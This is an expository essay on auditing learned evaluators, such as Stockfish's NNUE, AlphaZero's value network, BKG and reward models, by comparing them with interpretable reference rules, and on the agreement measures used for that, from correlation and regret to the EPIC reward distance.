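# Auditing learned evaluators against interpretable reference rules

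## Learned evaluators, written rules and the argument for comparing them

An evaluator is any function that gives a case a score, and a learned evaluator is a trained model that does this. Its score is meant to reflect, for example, how good a chess position or a chatbot's answer is, or how much danger a patient is in, based on their record. People wrote evaluators by hand long before they trained them. The beginner's chess rule that a queen is worth nine pawns is part of one. A written rule of this kind is called a reference rule when someone uses it to check a learned evaluator by running both on the same cases and comparing the scores.

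Chess is convenient for studying such comparisons. Chess programs have used both written and learned evaluators for the same job, and databases hold the exact result for positions with few pieces.

### How a chess program uses an evaluator

In principle, a machine could play chess without estimates. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, noted that every position is a win for White, a draw or a win for Black if both sides play perfectly, and that a machine could find out which by working backwards from the end of every possible game. But with about 30 legal moves per turn and games of about 40 moves, he calculated that some 10^120 variations start from the opening position, and that a machine examining one every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. In Nim, where players take matches from piles, a short calculation on the binary digits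 of the pile sizes shows which player can force a win. Nobody knows such a formula for chess, so programs use an approximate one and compensate for its errors by looking ahead.

The work therefore has two parts. Search follows possible moves and replies to a set of future positions, and static evaluation scores each of those positions without looking at later moves. In Shannon's small example, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, which makes nine positions at the end of the search. High scores favour White, so Black will answer each White move with the reply that leads to the lowest score. Those lowest scores are +1, −7 and −6. White's best choice is the first move, which secures +1 against best play. This procedure, called minimax, takes the maximum on White's turns and the minimum on Black's, and it extends to any depth. It uses only the scores at the end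 of the search, so one badly wrong score there can change the move.

Full minimax soon becomes too slow. Shannon estimated that looking three moves ahead for each side takes about 10^9 evaluations. Later programs reduced the work with alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches that cannot affect the result, and with riskier shortcuts that drop moves because they look poor. According to the FAQ of Stockfish, a chess engine stronger than any human player, version 15.1 considers on average about 1.5 of the 20 to 40 moves usually available at each half-move when it searches to a depth of 50 half-moves.

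### Shannon's formula, and one position scored by hand

Shannon's example of a static evaluation is a weighted count of the differences between the two sides. With Δ for White's number minus Black's, it comes to:

$$f = 200\,\Delta K + 9\,\Delta Q + 5\,\Delta R + 3\,(\Delta B + \Delta N) + \Delta P - 0.5\,(\Delta D + \Delta S + \Delta I) + 0.1\,\Delta M + \dots$$

K, Q, R, B, N and P stand for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I stand for doubled pawns (two on the same file), backward pawns (behind their neighbours, where other pawns cannot defend them) and isolated pawns (with no friendly pawn on a neighbouring file). M is mobility, measured as the number of legal moves. The king's weight of 200 exceeds the combined weight of everything else on the board, so checkmate outweighs any gain of material. The dots stand for further terms, and Shannon's appendix lists candidates,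 including passed pawns, rooks on open files, pins and attacks on the squares around the king.

In this example position, White has a king on g1, a rook on d1 and pawns on a2, f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a bishop on f6 and pawns on a7, b7, f7, g7 and h6. White's pawn on a2 is isolated, and no other pawn has any of the three weaknesses. White has 22 legal moves: 12 with the rook, 2 with the king and 8 with the pawns. If it were Black's turn, Black would have 19: 9 with the bishop, 3 with the king and 7 with the pawns.

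| Term | White | Black | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kings | 1 | 1 | 200 | 0 |
| Queens | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Rooks | 1 | 0 | 5 | +5 |
| Bishops and knights | 0 | 1 | 3 | −3 |
| Pawns | 4 | 5 | 1 | −1 |
| Doubled, backward and isolated pawns | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Legal moves | 22 | 19 | 0.1 | +0.3 |
| **Score** | | | | **+0.8** |

This formula puts White ahead by slightly less than a pawn. Anyone who doubts the result can see how it was calculated and argue, for example, that half a pawn is too large a penalty for the pawn on a2.

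Shannon offered the formula only as an illustration. He called the weights 0.5 and 0.1 rough estimates and said that chess principles of this sort have only "a kind of statistical validity", since each probably has a counterexample. He also restricted the formula to quiet positions, in which no exchange of pieces is under way. The position above shows why. Suppose White moves the rook to d8, giving check. The material count is still +1, but Black's bishop takes the rook on the next move and the count drops to −4. A program that stopped to evaluate between those two moves would be wrong by a rook. Shannon therefore proposed continuing the search until the position is quiet and applying the formula only there.

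### How three later evaluators produce a score

Stockfish's classical, human-written evaluation was a much larger formula of the same type. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the version that won a computer championship in 2016. The program turns a position *s* into a list of handcrafted features φ(*s*), such as material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get the score v(*s*, *w*) = φ(*s*)ᵀ*w*. The developers set the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. As in Shannon's scheme, the sum is reliable only in quiet positions, so the program first plays out pending captures and checks in a short additional search, called the quiescence search.

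In August 2020 Stockfish added a second evaluator, a small neural network of a type called NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"). A mathematics blog post, cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine*, explains how the early version worked. The network's input is two lists, one for each king, and each list has 41,024 entries that are either 0 or 1. An entry is 1 if that king is on a particular square and a particular piece is on another. A matrix of trained weights condenses each list to 256 numbers. The program joins the two sets of numbers, limits every value to the range from 0 to 127, and passes them through two layers of 32 units to a single output, the score for the player about to move. An ordinary move changes only two entries in each list and a capture three, so the program can update the 256 numbers with a few additions and subtractions instead of recomputing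 them. That makes the network fast enough for a search that visits tens of millions of positions per second.

The weights were trained on millions of positions, each labelled with the score that the classical version of Stockfish had reached after a deep search. The network therefore learned to give, without searching, roughly the score that the written formula gave after a deep search. According to cp4space, the process can repeat, with the improved engine producing the targets for the next network. The design has changed several times since. Stockfish 16.1 removed the classical evaluation entirely, and version 18 added "Threat Inputs" to the network's first layer.

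DeepMind's program AlphaZero started without any written evaluation to imitate. Its network takes a position and returns a probability for each possible next move and a value *v* between −1 and +1. This value, which *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) describes as a neural network evaluation function, estimates the expected result of the game when a win counts +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. A value of 0.4 could therefore mean either 40% wins and 60% draws or 70% wins and 30% losses. AlphaZero trains on games it plays against itself. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) explains that new games keep entering a queue while old ones drop out, and that training adjusts the network to fit the moves and results of the games in the queue. For the value, training minimises the squared error (*z* − *v*)², where *z* is the actual result. If similar positions sometimes lead to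 wins and sometimes to draws, the mean result gives the smallest average squared error, so *v* comes to approximate the expected result.

AlphaZero also replaces minimax with a Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many simulated lines and averages the values found along them. Silver and colleagues give a reason that is relevant to any learned evaluator. A deep network can represent more than a weighted sum can, but it may also introduce "spurious approximation errors". They argue that averaging tends to cancel these errors, whereas minimax carries the largest of them through to the choice of move. The larger network is also slower to run. In their match, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 70 million.

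These evaluators do not use the same unit. Chess engines traditionally report scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, so the +0.8 above would be 80 centipawns. With the arrival of NNUE, scores became less closely tied to material, and Stockfish redefined its scale so that +1.00 now means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent under fixed test conditions. A score of +1.00 from an older version therefore means something different. On the new scale, 0.00 means equal chances for both sides and, at that level of play, almost certainly a draw.

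Elo ratings measure the strength of a whole program. A player rated *d* points above an opponent is expected to score 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the available points, with a draw worth half a point. In an example from Stockfish, 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws give a score of 58.5%, or a lead of about 60 Elo. Developers test a new evaluator by putting it into the engine and playing tens of thousands of games against the old version. The first NNUE network was roughly 90 Elo stronger than the classical evaluation. Such a test measures the evaluator, search and speed together, and it does not show whether the score for any particular position is right.

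### The audit argument

Learned evaluators now do similar work outside games. A reward model scores a language model's answers during training, which pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers. A verifier checks whether an answer, such as the solution to a mathematics problem, is correct, and can be either an ordinary program or a trained model. A risk score estimates how likely a bad outcome is for a particular person, such as a patient dying in hospital or a defendant committing another offence.

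In all these settings somebody may want to know whether to rely on the learned scores, and comparison with a written rule suggests itself as a test. The reasoning behind the test usually stays implicit. Written out, it has four premises:

1. The reference rule is right on the cases where the auditor applies it.
2. The learned evaluator agrees with the rule on those cases.
3. That agreement shows that the evaluator tracks the right quantity, and not something that merely coincides with it on those cases.
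4. What holds of the evaluator on those cases also holds on hard ones.

The conclusion is that people can trust the evaluator on hard cases.

A case is simple here if the reference rule gets it right, and hard if the rule gets it wrong or cannot settle it. The first premise therefore means that the auditor has applied the rule only to simple cases.

If the first two premises hold, the rule's scores are close to the truth on a set of cases, and the evaluator's scores are close to the rule's. The evaluator's scores are then also close to the truth on that set, with an error no larger than the two margins of error added together. But the rule would have been enough for those cases, so the other two premises are needed to extend the result to cases where it would not be.

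A chess example shows the difference between the third and fourth premises. Suppose the auditor picks quiet positions in which one side is a rook ahead and everything else is level, and Shannon's formula and a network both favour that side every time. The quantity that matters is the expected result of the game, but a function that only counted each side's pieces, ignoring their type, would favour the same side in all of these positions. Premise 3 is that the network is doing something better than counting pieces. Premise 4 concerns different positions, such as those in which a player has given up a rook for an attack on the enemy king. The material count can then favour one side while the expected result favours the other, and the premise is that the network's scores still follow the expected result.

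The argument is appealing because, if it holds, auditors can use the cases people understand to judge a learned evaluator on the cases they don't. Those hard cases are the reason for training a network, since the written rule can't settle them. A reader can break the +0.8 above into its terms, object to one of them, change a weight and predict the effect on the score. The first NNUE network, by contrast, has about 10.5 million parameters in its input layer alone, and nobody assigned any of them a meaning in terms of chess. Comparing outputs avoids this difficulty because the auditor needs only the two lists of scores. The comparison also takes little effort, since the rule often exists already and takes almost no time to compute.

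## Kinds of reference rule and what each is good for

The first premise of the audit argument requires the reference rule to be right on the cases where the auditor applies it. How hard this is to satisfy depends on the kind of rule. There are at least four kinds, and a mismatch with the learned evaluator means something different for each.

### Four things that can serve as a reference

An exact rule gives the true answer to some question. The counting rules for a finished game of Go are exact, and so are endgame tablebases, the chess databases for positions with few pieces. A smaller example comes from backgammon, in which each player moves 15 pieces around a board according to the roll of two dice, and the first to take them all off wins. Hans Berliner began developing a backgammon program, BKG, in 1974 and gave it tables for the last stage, when players take their pieces off. The tables,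 described in *Experiences in Evaluation with BKG, a Program That Plays Backgammon* (Berliner, 1977), hold a player's chance of finishing within each number of rolls from one to eight, along with the average number of rolls needed. In one position, White can play a 2 in two ways. Berliner expected almost every human player to pick the move that leaves an average of 2.748 rolls, but the other move leaves a lower average of 2.739.

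An evaluator that ranked those two moves by speed and put the human choice first would be wrong. However, the table is exact only about the average number of rolls, which is not the same as the chance of winning. When BKG is far behind, it picks the move with the best chance of finishing in the number of rolls the opponent is likely to need, rather than the move with the lowest average. Similarly, chess tablebases give the result under perfect play, while AlphaZero's value estimates the average result of games between imperfect players. A value of 0.1 for a position that the tablebase lists as a draw may therefore be an accurate forecast.

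A heuristic score, such as Shannon's formula or Stockfish's classical evaluation, is an approximation. If it differs clearly from the network's score, at least one of the two is inaccurate, but the difference alone does not show which.

A benchmark player is an opponent of roughly known strength. *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion* (Berliner, 1980) reports that BKG 8.0 took 56% of the points against the best commercial backgammon machine, and that a later version, BKG 9.5, took 78% over 100 games. Such results rank whole programs but do not identify the positions that the weaker one misjudged. They also require many games, because luck with the dice has a large effect on a single short match, such as the match to seven points in which BKG 9.8 beat the world champion, Luigi Villa, 7–1 in July 1979. A heuristic score can also serve as a benchmark player if a program uses it to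 choose the move that leads to the highest score. Pubeval, a public backgammon evaluator that researchers have used as a common opponent, works this way.

A surrogate is a readable model fitted to the outputs of a learned evaluator. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, fitted a weighted sum of chess concepts to the scores of Stockfish's network. They note that the standard for a surrogate is fidelity, meaning how closely it reproduces the original, so a surrogate cannot show that the network is wrong. If a network overvalues knights by half a pawn, a faithful surrogate will repeat the mistake and give the knight a weight of about 3.5. Anyone who objects to the 3.5 is using their own knowledge of chess as the reference. The weights also depend partly on the fitting method. When Pálsson and Björnsson minimised squared error instead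 of absolute error, they got slightly lower piece values.

| Reference | Example | What a mismatch means |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rule | Endgame tablebase | The evaluator is wrong, if both answer the same question |
| Heuristic score | Shannon's formula | At least one of the two is wrong, or the rule does not apply to this case |
| Benchmark player | Commercial backgammon machine | One program plays better overall, for reasons the result does not reveal |
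| Surrogate | Weighted sum that imitates a network | The imitation is poor on this case |

Only an exact rule satisfies the first premise automatically. Exact rules are scarce, though, so most audits have to use heuristic scores.

### What makes a rule readable

The argument for a written rule depends on the rule being legible, which can mean that a reader can understand each term, that a person can work out the total, or that somebody knows why the weights have the values they do. A rule can be legible in one of these senses but not the others.

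The beginner's piece count keeps only Shannon's values of 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. Anyone who knows the pieces understands the terms and can add them up in a few seconds. The reasons for the numbers are less clear. On an empty board, a rook can reach 14 squares from anywhere and a bishop between 7 and 13, which is a good reason to value the rook more highly. But a knight can reach only 2 to 8 squares, and the count values it the same as a bishop. The values summarise players' experience and can't be calculated this way.

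Stockfish's classical evaluation is legible mainly in the sense that people can understand its terms. Pálsson and Björnsson list 13 concepts, including mobility, king safety, passed pawns, threats and space, and a chess player would recognise most of them. Working out the total by hand is impractical because each concept requires its own calculation. The engine computes each one with separate values for the middlegame and endgame, then mixes the two results according to the material left on the board. Pálsson and Björnsson's summary gives every concept a weight of 1.0, so how much each one contributes depends on the numbers used inside it.

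The reasons for those numbers are even harder to recover, because the numbers come partly from automatic tuning and test games. This process keeps numbers that help the engine as a whole, in combination with its search and all the other terms, so a number may not reflect how much, say, an isolated pawn actually weakens a position. A penalty that is too high on its own can still help the engine win games if it compensates for an error elsewhere in the formula.

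When the network and the rule disagree, readable terms let the auditor trace the mismatch to a term such as king safety or pawn structure. If a person can compute the rule's total, the auditor can check by hand that the program running the rule has no bug. To argue that the rule is right and the network wrong, the auditor also needs to know the reasons for the weights, because an engine's winning more games with a certain weight is weak evidence about one particular position.

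Exact references can also come without explanations. BKG's tables gave 2.739 and 2.748 for two moves, and Berliner had to compare sequences of future rolls to find out why they differed. The moves led to different results only if one of the next two rolls was a double one. From this and a similar example, he suggested a rule that people could use, which is to play to make the most of doubles when a small odd number of men is left.

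### Conditions of use

Even when computed correctly, a heuristic score can be right on one set of positions and badly wrong on another. The standard example is an exchange of queens. Suppose each side has a queen, two rooks, a bishop and six pawns, which add up to 28 points in the piece count. White's queen takes Black's queen, making the count 28 to 19. A black rook then takes the white queen, making it 19 to 19. The first and last counts are reasonable judgements of who is winning, but the middle one shows a nine-point lead that the next move cancels.

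Shannon's restriction to quiet positions deals with this problem inside a chess program, but an auditor has to apply it separately. If the auditor takes a position after every half-move of recorded games, the sample will contain many half-finished exchanges. A network that correctly scored the middle position close to zero would be charged with an error of nine pawns. The auditor can avoid this by leaving out positions with captures pending, or by playing out the captures before applying the rule.

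Other conditions of use depend on the type of endgame rather than on captures. The classical evaluation contains a term called Winnable, which, as Pálsson and Björnsson describe it, reduces the score in endgames that are known to be hard to win, such as a queen against a rook, or endings in which the two sides' bishops move on squares of opposite colours. The piece count makes no such reduction, and gives the side with the queen a four-point lead over the side with the rook. Stockfish's developers wrote this condition into the formula, but someone who audits with a plain piece count must know about these endings and exclude them.

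The first premise is therefore a claim about a rule together with a set of cases, and choosing the set takes knowledge that the rule does not contain. Excluding more positions makes the premise more likely to hold, but the auditor might have learned something about the network from them.

### From one formula to many in BKG

Berliner tried to build such conditions into the rule in BKG, his backgammon program. He chose backgammon because search could not compensate for a poor evaluation. Two dice give 21 distinct rolls, and an average position allows about 20 plays for each, so every further turn of lookahead multiplies the number of positions by about 400. BKG therefore had to choose its moves almost entirely from static scores.

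Until the end of 1976, BKG used a single weighted sum for all positions in which the two sides could still obstruct each other. Most of its strength came from two terms. One measured the danger that blots, which are men standing alone on a point, would be hit and sent back. The other measured how well a player's men blocked the opponent's path. Its weakness was that each feature had one weight for the whole game. Berliner compared this to saying that an orange is worth two apples, which may be correct on average but still be poor advice when there is a glut of oranges.

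He next divided the positions into classes and wrote a separate weighted sum for each. The program checked each position against the class descriptions in a fixed order and put any position that fitted none of them into a leftover class. Play improved, but new errors appeared at the borders between classes. BKG would not move from one class to another if this meant brief danger, unless it had no safe alternative. It also tended to keep enemy men trapped when releasing them would have led to a better position in the race to bear off, because the race formula included no credit for the trapped men.

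Berliner first tried adding functions that applied only when a move changed the class. The same position could then receive two different scores, depending on the position before it, and he abandoned the idea. He then used each weighted sum only to find the best move within its class. To choose between the best moves from different classes, BKG compared estimates of the chance of winning, which mean the same thing in every class.

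In one of his examples White has rolled a 6 and a 1 and can either run with one man or keep it back. Running exposes the man to 16 of Black's 36 possible rolls. If Black misses, White wins 85% of the time. If Black hits, White has 2 chances in 36 of escaping on the next roll, and then an even chance of winning. White's chance of winning after the run is therefore

$$\frac{20}{36}\times 0.85+\frac{16}{36}\times\frac{2}{36}\times 0.5\approx 0.48.$$

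A similar calculation over White's next roll gives about 0.57 for staying back, so staying back is the better play. Berliner called his input probabilities "very crude", but the two results are at least in the same unit.

Berliner (1979), in *On the Construction of Evaluation Functions for Large Domains*, later described the general fault and named it the blemish effect. It occurs where a small change in a position causes a sudden jump in its score. A program that can influence the change will hasten it if the score would rise and delay it if the score would fall. For example, a chess program's formula might reward a king in the corner during the middlegame and in the centre during the endgame, and define the endgame by a fixed amount of material. With its king in the corner, the program may avoid exchanging pieces just to stay above that threshold, although the endgame is coming anyway.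 In the example Berliner gave a year later, White moves a rook away to avoid such an exchange, which only makes Black's rook stronger.

His remedy was to change the weights gradually, so that a position becomes more of an endgame with each exchange. Stockfish follows the same principle by mixing middlegame and endgame values. A lecture slide on a checkers program, *Static Evaluation function*, describes another approach, which divides the game into five phases and rescales the formulas so that the score does not jump between phases.

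BKG 8.0, from before the change, solved 45% of the problems in an intermediate textbook, and BKG 9.7 solved 66%. Smoothness does not explain the whole gain, since Berliner also spent about eight more months working on the newer version. But he had used the same problems to set some of the older version's parameters, which should have favoured that version. A printed answer key is also a heuristic reference, and Berliner later stopped tuning the program on textbook problems partly because the book's answers were "quite often wrong".

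The borders in a rule like BKG's are a likely source of false alarms for an auditor. If the rule's score jumps at a border while the network's changes smoothly, the two can differ widely on one side because of where the rule's developers drew the border. Accuracy also varies between classes. In the 1977 test on the same textbook, BKG solved 47% of 74 problems, including 5 out of 5 on bearing off with no contact between the sides but only 2 out of 11 on bearing off while the sides could still hit each other. Problems typically had about three plausible answers, so guessing would have done better than 2 out of 11. An auditor therefore needs evidence that the rule is reliable in the class of positions where they mean to use it.

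### Checking a program when nobody knows the right answer

Software testers face the same difficulty with ordinary programs. They can run a program on any number of inputs, but they also need a way to tell whether each output is correct. They call a procedure that does this a test oracle, and the difficulty of finding one the test-oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) defines an oracle as a partial function, so it may give a verdict on some behaviour and none on the rest. A heuristic score with stated conditions of use fits this definition, and should return no verdict outside those conditions.

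Some programs are written because nobody knows the answers they compute. To test these, Davis and Weyuker proposed the pseudo-oracle in 1981. A second team writes its own version of the program, perhaps in another language, and the tester runs both versions on the same inputs. If the outputs differ, at least one version has a fault. A related method, N-version programming, runs several versions and chooses an output by vote.

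A chess evaluator is a program of this type because nobody knows the true value of most positions, and a written rule can act as its pseudo-oracle. The analogy is imperfect, though. Two evaluators seldom give identical scores, so the auditor has to decide how large a difference counts as a mismatch. The method also depends on the two versions being independent. The first NNUE network was trained on targets from searches that used the classical evaluation, so those two were not independent.

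Barr and colleagues also define two kinds of reliability: an oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. A comparison that accepts the network's answer whenever the rule gives the same one is unsound if the two ever share an error, and incomplete if the rule is ever wrong where the network is right. A written rule that is weaker than the network will therefore reject many correct answers, but it can still be useful as a heuristic. Cem Kaner, a teacher of software testing, describes oracles this way in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, as devices that help with decisions but sometimes point to the wrong one.

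A weak reference can find errors in a stronger evaluator because it only has to be right on the cases where the evaluator is wrong. A beginner can notice that a grandmaster has left a queen undefended. Suppose an auditor uses both a network and a rule to judge which side is winning in 1,000 positions, each of which has a winning side. The network is wrong on 20 positions and the rule on 150. If the errors are independent, the rule will also be wrong on 15% of the network's 20 errors, or 3 positions. The two will then disagree on 164 positions, 17 where the network is wrong and 147 where the rule is wrong. By examining only those 164 positions, the auditor will find 17 of the network's 20 errors.

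The auditor still needs a third source to decide which side is right in each of the 164 cases, and the rule will be wrong in most of them. But the network is wrong on about 10% of these positions, compared with 2% of the original set. Agreement is also informative, since the network is wrong on only 3 of the 836 positions where the answers match, or about 0.4%.

All of this depends on the errors being independent. If the network's 20 errors all fall among the rule's 150, the answers differ on 130 positions and the rule is wrong on all of them, so comparing the answers reveals none of the network's errors. All 20 are in the other 870 positions, where the two agree, which gives the network an error rate of 2.3% there, compared with 2% over the whole set.

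## How agreement between two evaluators is measured

In the example of 1,000 positions, each evaluator only picked the winning side, so the two either agreed on a position or didn't. Evaluators usually give numbers, though, and two lists of numbers can match closely in one respect and badly in another. The second premise of the audit argument, that the learned evaluator agrees with the rule on the chosen cases, is therefore indefinite until the auditor chooses a measure of agreement, a threshold for sufficient agreement, and the set of cases. Below, $x_i$ is the rule's score for case $i$, $y_i$ is the network's score for it, and $n$ is the number of cases.

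### Putting both scores on one scale

Subtracting one score from another makes sense only if equal differences matter equally, and in centipawns they don't. Lichess, a free chess website, gives the example of a move that loses 300 centipawns. In an equal position this is a major blunder, but in a game that is already won or lost it makes almost no difference. The site therefore converts a score of $c$ centipawns into a winning percentage. A forum post, *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, quotes the formula, which simplifies to

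$$W(c)=\frac{100}{1+e^{-0.00368208\,c}}.$$

An increase from 0 to 300 centipawns raises the percentage from 50 to 75, but an increase from 900 to 1,200 adds only about 2 points. A difference of 300 centipawns between two evaluators may therefore be a serious disagreement or hardly any.

The forum post also points out that Stockfish's own curve, on which +1.00 means a 50% chance of winning, is much steeper. Nearly all the other games at that score are draws, so the auditor has to decide what a draw is worth before comparing the two curves. LCZero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020), from the project behind the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero, explains that counting a draw as half a win gives an expected score, $E = P(\text{win}) + \tfrac12 P(\text{draw})$. At +1.00 this is about 0.75 on Stockfish's curve and 0.59 on Lichess's. An auditor who used one curve for the rule and the other for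 the network would find a gap of 16 points even if both the rule and the network scored a position at +1.00.

Stockfish adopted this scale in November 2022, according to *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815* (2022) from Next Chess Move, a site that tests development versions of the engine. The curve still changes between versions. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) records a later refit, which sets one pawn equal to 304 of the engine's internal units. With the new parameters, the chance of winning is below 1% at 0.00 and about 99% at +2.00. The refit changes only the displayed values, not how the engine plays.

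Expected score, from 0 to 1, is a reasonable common scale. AlphaZero's value $v$ converts to it as $(v+1)/2$, and Stockfish can display its win, draw and loss probabilities. A formula like Shannon's doesn't produce probabilities, so the auditor has to fit a curve to the results of real games, preferably games other than those the test positions come from.

### Correlation, explained variance and rank

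The most common measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation,

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2\,\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}},$$

where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the two means. It runs from −1 to 1 and equals 1 when the pairs of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line. The line can have any slope and any starting point. A network that always gave twice the rule's score plus one pawn would have a correlation of 1 with the rule, although it would put White a pawn ahead in every position that the rule considers level.

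Explained variance is the square of this number. If the auditor fits a straight line $\hat y_i = a + b x_i$ that predicts the network's scores from the rule's with the smallest squared error, then

$$r^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}.$$

The differences $y_i-\hat y_i$ are the residuals. A correlation of 0.9 gives an $r^2$ of 0.81, which leaves 19% of the variation in the network's scores unexplained. Comparisons of Stockfish's written evaluation with neural networks often report $r^2$. Replacing the fitted line with the rule's own scores gives a stricter test, because offsets and differences of scale then count as errors. The result can then be negative.

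Rank correlation uses only the order of the cases. Spearman's version replaces each score with its rank and computes the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Kendall's version is based on the number of pairs of cases that the two evaluators put in the same order, $C$, and the number they put in opposite orders, $D$. With no ties, $\tau=(C-D)/(C+D)$, so a $\tau$ of 0.8 means that they order 90% of the pairs alike. Converting centipawns to percentages changes neither correlation, provided that the same rising curve applies to every position.

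For reward models the usual measure is also based on order. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, define ranking accuracy on a set of test examples, each with a prompt, one preferred answer $y^+$ and $K$ worse answers $y^-_1,\dots,y^-_K$. The reward model passes an example if it scores the preferred answer above all the others:

$$\text{Acc}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{examples}} \mathbf 1\Big[\max_k\, r(y^-_k)<r(y^+)\Big].$$

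Here $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. When each example has three worse answers, random scores would pass 25% of the examples. This measure compares only answers to the same prompt, so a reward model can give every answer to one prompt a score that is too high without losing accuracy.

### Agreement on decisions, and what a wrong decision costs

Often the auditor cares less about the scores than about the decisions that follow from them. The simplest check is how often both evaluators favour the same side:

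$$A=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf 1[\operatorname{sign}(x_i)=\operatorname{sign}(y_i)].$$

Scores near zero need separate treatment, because +0.01 and −0.01 would otherwise count as a complete mismatch. The agreement rate also needs to be compared with the rate expected by chance. If White is ahead in 80% of the positions, two evaluators that each favoured White 80% of the time at random would match on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of them.

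A program uses its evaluator to choose between moves, so the auditor can also count the positions in which both evaluators choose the same move. Errors that raise every move's score by the same amount don't affect this measure. But it gives every mismatch the same weight. In Berliner's bearing-off position, the move that most people would choose and the best move in the table count as a full mismatch, although the first is worse by only 0.009 of a roll on average.

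Regret measures the cost. Let $q(s,m)$ be the value that an adjudicator, a third source that decides between the two evaluators, gives to move $m$ in position $s$, and let $m_y(s)$ be the network's choice. Then

$$\text{regret}(s)=\max_m q(s,m)-q(s,m_y(s)).$$

Suppose the adjudicator gives three moves expected scores of 0.62, 0.61 and 0.20. A network that picks the second move has a regret of 0.01, and one that picks the third has a regret of 0.42. Regret can also be calculated for the rule's choices, so unlike correlation, it can show which evaluator does better. This comparison is only as reliable as the adjudicator's scores. If the rule is the adjudicator, its regret is zero by definition.

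### Ninety decided positions and ten balanced ones

These measures can give very different impressions of the same scores. Take 100 positions. In 45 of them both evaluators give +5, and in another 45 both give −5. The other 10 positions are balanced. In five of those the rule gives +0.5 and the network −0.5, and in the other five the signs are the other way round. Both means are zero, so the correlation is

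$$r=\frac{90\times 25-10\times 0.25}{90\times 25+10\times 0.25}=\frac{2247.5}{2252.5}\approx 0.998.$$

The explained variance is 0.996, even though the evaluators favour opposite sides in all ten balanced positions, where their correlation is −1. These positions barely affect the overall figure because the formula sums products of scores. A decided position contributes 25 to the sums, while a balanced one contributes only 0.25.

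Changing the scale makes little difference. Spearman's rank correlation, with tied positions sharing their average rank, is also 0.998, and converting the scores with Lichess's formula gives a Pearson correlation of 0.996. Even with only 10 decided positions and 90 balanced ones, the correlation would be 0.83, although the evaluators would then favour opposite sides in 90% of the positions. In the original mix, they agree on who is better in 90% of the positions. That figure is fairer, but it doesn't show that they agree on every position that anyone could judge by counting the pieces and disagree on all the others, so a reader could mistake the disagreements for scattered errors.

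### EPIC: removing differences that cannot matter

Reinforcement learning has a more formal theory of agreement, because researchers often need to compare a learned reward function with the true one. An agent takes an action $a$ in a state $s$, moves to a state $s'$ and receives a reward $R(s,a,s')$. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its return is the expected total reward, with a reward $t$ steps in the future multiplied by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ below 1.

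The usual way to test a learned reward function was to train a policy on it and see how the policy behaved. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, object that this takes a lot of computing and can miss errors in the function. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned function ranks A first, C second and B last. The agent still goes to A, so the test misses the error. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least.

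Their alternative, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), compares the two functions directly. It first removes differences that cannot change the best policy, in particular those due to potential shaping. Shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state. This adds $\gamma\Phi(s')$ when the agent arrives in $s'$ and subtracts $\Phi(s')$ when it leaves one step later, and the two amounts cancel after discounting. In the long run only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which is the same for every policy because it depends only on the starting state.

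To remove shaping, EPIC converts each reward function to a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb E\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

The average is taken over states $S$ and $S'$ and actions $A$ drawn from distributions the auditor chooses. If shaping lowered every reward for leaving $s$ by one unit, the average $R(s,A,S')$ is also one unit lower, so subtracting it cancels the change. The term for $s'$ cancels the effect of shaping on the arrival state, and the last term removes constant shifts.

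For example, suppose an environment has two states, X and Y, a single action, and $\gamma=0.5$. If the reward is zero everywhere, adding shaping with $\Phi(X)=0$ and $\Phi(Y)=1$ changes the rewards to 0 for staying in X, 0.5 for moving from X to Y, −1 for moving back and −0.5 for staying in Y. With uniform averages, the standard form of the move from X to Y is 0.5 − 0.375 − 0.25 + 0.125 = 0. The other three are also zero, so the standard form removes the apparent preferences that shaping introduced.

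EPIC then computes the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised functions over a chosen distribution of transitions and converts it to a distance,

$$D=\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}.$$

Because correlation ignores scale, multiplying a reward function by a positive number does not change the distance. The distance is 0 for perfect correlation and 1 for perfect negative correlation. In one of Gleave and colleagues' tests on a small grid, two reward functions that looked quite different had a distance of 0. Two others had a distance of 0.27, although they led to the same best route. They penalised falling off a "cliff" differently, which matters once the agent can slip.

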